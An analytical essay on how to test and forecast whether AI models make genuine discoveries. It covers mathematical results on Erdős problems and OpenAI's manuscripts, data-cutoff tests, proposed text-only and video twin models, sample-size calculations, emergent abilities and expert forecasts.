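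Each model gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It works without internet access or human help, but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Two successes are weak evidence that Astra is better, because if two equally good models had two successes between them, the same model would get both about half the time. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence, since Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

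With larger budgets and other variations, Astra solved three more problems, making five in all. Adamczewski and Bloom don't count these three towards its score. They spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the original run. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts.

The repeats also help to rule out retrieval, because a model reproducing a forgotten paper would probably have given the same argument each time. After a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski judged that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to problem 126 also used three.

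By 29 October, people and models together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI this time disclosed roughly how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, and that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives about 9 per cent, but a family isn't the same as a solved problem, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the failed problems were.

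OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof.

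Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts related to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

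A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the open problem, and to judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. The proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two solutions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

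In a later case, OpenAI said in October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, so outsiders have no reason yet to count the result as a discovery.

But checking is getting much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September, and could do it in 30 hours by November. As some indication of how often people make mistakes, the article also reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers when it translated a famous classification theorem.

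### Search, recombination and new ideas

A correct solution to an open problem may contain no important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many solutions rearrange known techniques, and that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems that models solved early were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods.

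Astra's solution to Erdős problem 1, one of its three extra solutions, has a better claim to be an insight. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number N can be in a set of n numbers. He conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as you like:

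for every ε > 0, some such set of n numbers has N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ

This has to hold for every ε, so no list of examples could prove it. Astra's argument constructs a sequence of ever larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns each matrix into a set of numbers. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found a more natural way to express it, in terms of lattices. He cautions that mathematicians have not yet fully understood the five solutions, so it is too early to know how much in this one is new.

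The Navier–Stokes result relied more on earlier work and on a very large search. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach it used. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives a running time of about 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time. Two mathematicians also alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas, which the company denies. Even if the proof is correct and OpenAI didn't use those ideas, the result isn't good evidence that a model came up with the central idea.

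These tests also give the AI system the question to answer. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may be evidence that a model can pose its own questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that a few of the questions were so specific that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this.

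The results show that a model trained on existing kinds of data can make discoveries. They don't show whether video helped, because outsiders don't know what these models trained on. OpenAI hasn't named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

### Discoveries outside mathematics

Patel's example was a medical cure, and there is much less evidence of that kind. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years, and that the group says it shared its findings with Claude. If it did, some of what looks like the model's idea may have come from the conversation. Before crediting a model with a discovery, testers therefore have to examine its prompts as well as its training data.

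Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using questions from two research papers that were still unpublished. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they suggest that being able to carry out every step of a project doesn't guarantee a result that experts will accept.

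Mathematics may be the easiest field for a model to make discoveries in. A computer can check a proof in hours, while a new drug needs years of trials, and a model can attempt a proof thousands of times at little cost. One way to test a model in sciences where results take longer to check is to ask it about discoveries that people have made but it has never read about.

### Training a model on nothing after a certain date

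In a *data-cutoff test*, researchers train a model only on material from before a chosen date and see whether it can work out what people found later. Grading is quicker than for an open problem because the answers are already known, and the model can't have memorized them if the researchers kept later material out.

The easiest version of this test uses an existing model and results published after its training cutoff. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, such as having activity in a brain region fall instead of rise. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the one with the lower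 perplexity as the model's choice.

On average, the models chose correctly 81 per cent of the time and neuroscientists 63 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none.

This is good evidence that models can predict unpublished results from patterns in earlier work. It is weaker evidence of insight, because scientists had already thought of the experiment, including which part of the brain to look at, and the model only had to choose between two outcomes, such as "rose" and "fell".

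In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love then tested how much training data such predictions need. They trained a model with only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing, and it did about as well as the human experts. The largest current corpora are more than 20,000 times as big. Evidently, a model can make good predictions in one field after training on a small amount of relevant text.

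Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more ambitious version, in which a model is trained on nothing later than the early 1900s to see whether it arrives at relativity, as Einstein did. The difficulty of this test depends heavily on the exact year. Hendrik Lorentz published the equations at the heart of special relativity in 1904, so a model with a cutoff at the end of that year would need a new interpretation of equations it already had. With a cutoff ten years earlier, it would also have to find most of the mathematics.

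Researchers have begun to train models that could take such a test. The University of Zurich and its partners trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946, on 80 billion tokens of dated text, about a quarter of what GPT-3 was trained on. If a model like this failed to discover relativity, the reason might be that it was too small or trained on too little text, and not that models can't have such ideas, so failure would be much less informative than success.

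An old cutoff is nearly useless for testing whether video helps, because little film existed in 1904 and almost all of it was silent. Researchers could add modern footage, but it shows aeroplanes, computer screens and satellite pictures. Even silent film of falling cups would give the model something physicists of the time didn't have, although it wouldn't reveal relativity.

### Leaks and hindsight

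Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is harder than sorting documents by date. A website may date an article to 2019 even though its author updated it in 2024, and a new edition of a Victorian book may have a modern introduction. Researchers often post papers or discuss them at conferences months before publication. If the developers use a current model to correct scanned text or write practice conversations, some of that model's knowledge may also end up in the training data.

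One way to check a historical model's training data for leaks is to ask the model about events after its cutoff. If a model with a 1904 cutoff can name the winner of the First World War, its data includes later material. But passing this check doesn't prove that the data is clean, because it could still include a single misdated paper that describes a later discovery.

Questions can give away the answer even if the data is clean. A tester who asks a model with only the knowledge available in 1854 "Which water pump is causing the cholera?" has already revealed John Snow's idea that water spreads the disease. "Why are so many people dying near Broad Street?" gives away less, but it still reveals that location matters. A fairer prompt would supply the death records and medical writing of the time and ask for explanations and a way to test each one.

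Hindsight also affects which questions testers choose. If they use only famous discoveries, a model that always favours the surprising answer will do well, so the test also needs cases where the surprising idea turned out to be wrong. A model could also do well by making many guesses. A list of 1,000 possible causes of cholera would probably include contaminated water, but a doctor in 1854 couldn't have investigated them all. Limiting the model to three ranked explanations would test whether it can tell which of its ideas are good.

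### Twin models with and without video

The claim about video calls for models that differ in their training data and take the same data-cutoff test. Three models of the same size could start from the same 10 trillion tokens of text, all from before the end of 2023. Each then trains on another 10 trillion tokens, so all three take the same compute:

- The text-only twin reads the same text a second time.
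- The video twin trains on 10 trillion tokens of video from before the cutoff.
- The extra-text model reads 10 trillion tokens of new text from before the cutoff.

The extra-text model shows whether more text would have worked better than video. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, the video twin needs about 11 million hours of footage. LAION's collection has 13.5 million hours, although some of it is probably too recent.

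If the video soundtracks include lectures whose words are missing from the text-only twin's training data, the video twin may do better because of those words. The researchers could remove the sound or give transcripts to all three models. They should also give all three the same reinforcement learning and thinking time.

The questions would come from discoveries made after 2023, and other researchers would write them before anyone had seen the models' answers. It would be useful to divide the questions beforehand into those from fields where seeing the world might plausibly help, such as animal behaviour or the mechanics of soft materials, and those from fields where it shouldn't, such as number theory. An improvement only in the first group would mean that video supplies useful knowledge about visible things. An improvement in both would support the larger claim that video makes a model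 more insightful in general.

Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they would accept a correct idea in unfamiliar words. If they found an idea that differed from the published discovery but might be true, the researchers could set it aside for testing, because rejecting it would penalize the originality that the test is meant to measure.

### How many questions the test needs

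Suppose the text-only twin makes 10 per cent of the discoveries and the video twin makes 15 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test), and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the *significance level*). If each model answers its own separate set of questions, the number needed per model is approximately

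n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With success rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions per model, which is ten times as many as FrontierMath Erdős has.

Giving both twins the same questions is more efficient. Questions that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better, so only those that one twin solves and the other doesn't count. If b is the share that only the video twin solves and c the share that only the text-only twin solves, the formula becomes

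n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

In every row of the table, the text-only twin solves 10 per cent of the questions and the video twin 15 per cent. The rows differ in how many questions both twins solve.

| Solved by both | Only by the video twin | Only by the text-only twin | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 13.5% | 8.5% | 680 |
| 8% | 7% | 2% | 270 |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 150 |

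The first row assumes that one twin's success is independent of the other's, so pairing saves only the work of writing a second set of questions. The second row is more realistic, because many of the same questions would probably be easy for both twins if they share 10 trillion tokens of text. In that case, about 270 shared questions might be enough.

The questions also have to be independent. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern the same kind of number set, and he notes that a single insight might conceivably solve all seven. If questions come in groups of m and the correlation between results within a group is r, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For groups of seven with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4, so about 2,700 questions are needed instead of 680.

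Lower success rates have a similar effect. An improvement from 3 to 4.5 per cent is also an increase of half, but detecting it takes about 2,500 questions per model. Researchers who train small models to save money may find that they all score close to zero, as four of the five leading models did on Bloom's problems. They would then need easier questions, which would make the test more like a test of skill.

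Getting the answers would cost much less than training the models. At the $300 per problem that Epoch allows, 680 questions would cost $204,000 per model. But random starting points also make models differ, so researchers would need to train several pairs of models to show that video caused the difference, however many questions they ask.

All these numbers are for detecting a modest benefit. If video raised a model's chance of making each discovery from 0.5 to 50 per cent, 20 questions would normally be enough, because the video twin would answer about ten and the text-only twin probably none.

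## Whether sudden gains from more data can be forecast

A change that barely lowers a model's loss can raise its success rate from 0.5 to 50 per cent on tasks like the 100-step job described earlier, where a single mistake ruins the result.

### A task with fifty steps

Suppose such a task has 50 steps. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is

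success = p⁵⁰ = e^(−50 × loss)

Here the loss is −ln p, the model's loss on one step.

| Reliability per step | Loss per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 95% |

Raising reliability from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the loss by 0.118, but the model still fails almost every time. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the loss by only 0.095, yet the success rate rises from 0.5 per cent to about 61 per cent.

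A thousandfold increase in data could cause such a jump. Suppose the loss per step starts at 0.105 and falls with more data as fast as the data term in Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law. With a thousand times the data, the model would finish 66 per cent of its tasks instead of 0.5 per cent. With the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues reported, it would finish 47 per cent.

Both figures assume that more data can remove the whole loss per step. If a third of the loss comes from the model's limited size, or from steps that the new data doesn't cover, success can never exceed 17 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much loss would remain however much data was added, and scaling laws for ordinary text don't provide that number. Real steps aren't independent either. A model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, while one that misunderstands the task may get every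 step wrong.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts 137 abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix.

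One of the cases shows the risk of ruling out an ability too early. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The small experiments on video could be misleading in the same way.

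Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against compute and model size, not the amount of data. Many of the model families they studied were trained on the same amount of data at every size. Their examples of sudden gains therefore don't show that more data alone can produce one.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers, as in the 50-step example. More than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the option the model rates most likely is correct.

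The team tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance. Small tests can easily miss this, because a model that succeeds on 0.5 per cent of tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of completing none out of 100.

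By changing the measure, the team also deliberately made an ability seem to appear suddenly in networks that reconstruct pictures. Nobody had thought of these networks as having emergent abilities.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A proof with one false step out of 50 is invalid, so a mathematician cares about the strict score. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

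### Thresholds that survive a change of measure

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

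On the exam questions, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. Another gradual measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. It supported the threshold less clearly because it began to improve earlier. Du and colleagues argue that this needn't reflect a better grasp of the task, since a model can improve its Brier score just by guessing less confidently.

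Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they had reached it through greater size or more training data, so more data can move a model past a threshold. But by the scaling laws for text, extra data can lower the loss of a model like Llama 3 8B by at most 0.03 to 0.08. More text alone would make an ability appear suddenly only if the ability's threshold lay within that small distance below the model's current loss. The threshold of 2.2 doesn't help locate others, because its value depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

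Later studies have looked for the cause inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during the training of small models, using several continuous measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces some abilities to *attention heads*, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to draw on. In its experiments, altering the signals in a few heads could bring out an ability before the model would have acquired it naturally.

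The paper supports the hypothesis that a model learns many small skills, each abruptly. If there were 10,000 skills and each lowered the average loss by 0.0001, the loss would appear to fall smoothly even though the model learned every skill suddenly. Larger models learn these skills faster on average, but chance affects when a model learns a particular one. A forecaster might therefore predict the overall rate of learning well but not when a model will acquire a certain ability.

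### From loss to test scores

To forecast a larger model's test score, developers usually predict its loss with a scaling law, then use a second formula to convert that loss into a score.

The first stage is more reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that returns to scale have been predictable across six orders of magnitude in model size, but that this is an empirical pattern and may not hold beyond the range observed so far. It adds that the pattern applies to technical measures rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

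For the second stage, researchers often use a formula such as

score = a · e^(c·x) + b

Here x measures the model's prediction error on a separate collection of text, and the researchers fit a, b and c to the results of smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39 per cent) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped late.

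The true share of predictable tests may be higher. Lourie and colleagues counted late jumps as irregular, although an S-shaped curve could describe them. They also found that one test, BoolQ, seemed to show no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar. The trend appeared in another study with a wider range of models. They say better methods may solve some of these problems.

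Other results from the same paper are more worrying for anyone comparing kinds of training data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of conversational questions, RedPajama seemed to give better scores for the same loss when they measured the loss on web text. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, C4 seemed better, even though the test scores had not changed.

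*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that loss corresponds well to ability only when the training data stays the same. The relation can hold even if the model's size, design or tokens change. But adding video changes the data, so a developer can't assume that a curve fitted to text-only models still applies. A model trained on video might have the same text loss as a text-only model but do better or worse at spatial puzzles.

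*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict how a model's scores will develop from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, instead of choosing a formula in advance. On 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for model families it had not learned from. This is an improvement for ordinary tests, but the average error can be small even if the error is large on the few tests where a sudden gain occurs.

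### Forecasts from many public models

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests. The team used 77 models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
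2. Reduce each model's scores to a few numbers that capture most of the differences. Three numbers accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first of them, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80 per cent.
3. Check how these numbers rise with compute. Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the numbers to scores on a harder task, using only weaker models, and use the curve to predict the scores of stronger ones.

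Written as formulas, the last two steps are

S = θ · log(compute) + ν

log-odds of error = β · S + α

S stands for the model's abilities. θ and ν differ between families, while β and α belong to the task.

Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. A gain can therefore be steep but still predictable. It might look like a sudden jump to someone who had tested only a few models, because the shape of the curve becomes clear only with more of them, such as the 77 tested here.

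The method is hard to apply to the claim about video because θ and ν, which describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, depend on the family's training data. A model trained mostly on video would start a new family with unknown values for both. Researchers would first have to train several such models to estimate them, and the method was meant to avoid that expense.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how long such forecasts stay valid. They used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, they used earlier models to estimate the score that only the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked these estimates against later models.

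On four of the six tests, the share of later models that stayed within the limit differed from the forecast by less than 2 per cent. But in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so developers got better results from the same pretraining compute. A forecast based on compute would have been too low in the field where models have since made most of their discoveries.

### Making an ability appear early

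*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to forecast success on tasks where current models score no better than chance. Researchers fine-tune the models on examples of the task, which allows weaker models to succeed. The more examples they use, the weaker a model can be and still succeed. They measure how this threshold shifts with the number of examples, and use the pattern to estimate how good a future model must be to succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

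The method can give advance warning of an ability that ordinary tests miss. But it needs solved examples, and it assumes that training on them reveals the same ability that a larger model would develop by itself. A small model might instead learn a shortcut that works only on that kind of question.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the scores of smaller models that receive hints help to predict how larger models will do without hints.

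### Forecasting insight

All these methods need a measure on which weaker models score differently, and tests of discovery don't yet provide one. In FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models solved none of the problems. Many S-shaped curves fit four zeros and one small positive score, and they would give very different forecasts for the next model.

Repeated attempts could give a more gradual measure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. A test with one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one proof. If a better model's chance were 1 in 1,000, researchers could detect the improvement long before either model became reliable. At FrontierMath Erdős's limit of $300 an attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost up to $3 million per problem. The method also works only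 where a computer can check the answers. It would not work for drug ideas, for example, because nobody can run 10,000 drug trials.

Testing models with hints might be a cheaper way to forecast sudden gains. To test whether a model could make John Snow's discovery that cholera spreads through water, researchers could first give it only the death records and the medical writing of 1854. If it failed, they could add a map, then the location of the pumps, and finally the suggestion that water might carry the disease. The model's score would be the amount of help it needed. If models trained on more data needed steadily less help, researchers could extrapolate to the amount of data at which a model would need none. The last hint gives away the insight, however, so a model that needs it has shown only skill, and the trend may not continue to the point where a model has to find the idea alone.

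A third possibility is to measure the probability a model assigns to the text of a discovery made after its data cutoff. This probability would change gradually as models improved. BrainBench used a similar method to predict results in neuroscience. However, the same idea can be worded in many ways, so a model could score better just by becoming more familiar with how scientists write. The measure also tests whether a model can recognize a good idea, which is easier than coming up with one.

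Fine-tuning is the least suitable method. Researchers could train a model on past discoveries, but each new discovery is supposed to differ from those before it. If a few thousand examples were enough to teach a model to make such discoveries, the discoveries would probably share a pattern, and following that pattern would be a skill.

### What experts expect from scale

Without a measure to extrapolate, people often turn to expert opinion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a March 2025 report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The headline mentions only language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches to AI.

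About 67 per cent of the survey's 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so those who answered on any one topic may not represent the whole group. The questions on *embodied AI*, which studies systems with a physical body, were answered by 31 per cent, and 75 per cent of these agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, about 62 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

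According to the report's chapter on embodied AI, passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, as the kitten experiment suggests, but a system may not strictly need a body to learn what causes what. The chapter contains no measurements.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for probabilities and dates, which later events can prove wrong. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. It also has 60 *superforecasters*, people who made very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

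In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The experts disagreed widely, and most of them expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies had been predicting.

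In spring 2026, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 per cent that they will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

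Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. Someone who gives an outcome a 30 per cent chance may still expect hardly any colleagues to choose it as the most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error over this kind of question, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

None of these questions was about the effect of a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in data. The AAAI question comes closest, but it combines data with compute and model size, is about AGI rather than insight, and sets no date for checking the answer.

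### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares median forecasts with results. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the last from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
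| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

The forecasts for 2025 were reasonably good. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although the best score had jumped from 2 per cent to 24 per cent when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The Cybench forecast was the clearest miss. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3 per cent, but later raised that figure to 72.6 per cent.

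The experts' forecasts were much less accurate for LiveCodeBench Pro, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The institute notes that the questions on this test change, so later scores could be lower. It had also found that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the older tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

The sharpest rise came on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can explain only a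 little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

Few experts seem to have expected this. AIGazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that 23 per cent of the panel's experts thought AI would solve FrontierMath by 2030, and that the panel put the chance of AI solving or greatly helping with a Millennium Prize Problem by then at 20 per cent. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, that event has already happened. This alone wouldn't show the estimate was wrong, because events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. The repeated underestimates across different tests are stronger evidence that the experts were too cautious.

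### Past underestimates and the claim about data

Experts have underestimated AI before, which is a good reason to give less weight to sceptical forecasts, including the AAAI survey. But their record isn't evidence that more data would do more than they expect.

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores for certain dates but did not predict how much each cause of progress would contribute. Companies changed their training methods, their models' thinking time and their software along with the data, so someone who expected 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro may have judged the effect of more data correctly but underestimated reinforcement learning.

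Suppose someone gave the claim about video a 20 per cent chance before these results, and scores then rose faster than expected. If that rise was equally likely whether or not the claim was true, they should still give it a 20 per cent chance. The rise should increase that figure only if fast progress was more likely when video makes models insightful than when it doesn't. There is little reason to think it was, since models improved quickly after changes that had nothing to do with video.

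A useful forecast would isolate the effect of the data. Before anyone trains the three models proposed earlier for the data-cutoff test, a panel could predict how many discoveries each will make. If the video twin then made many more discoveries than predicted, and the other two made about as many as predicted, the panel would have underestimated the effect of video rather than AI progress in general.
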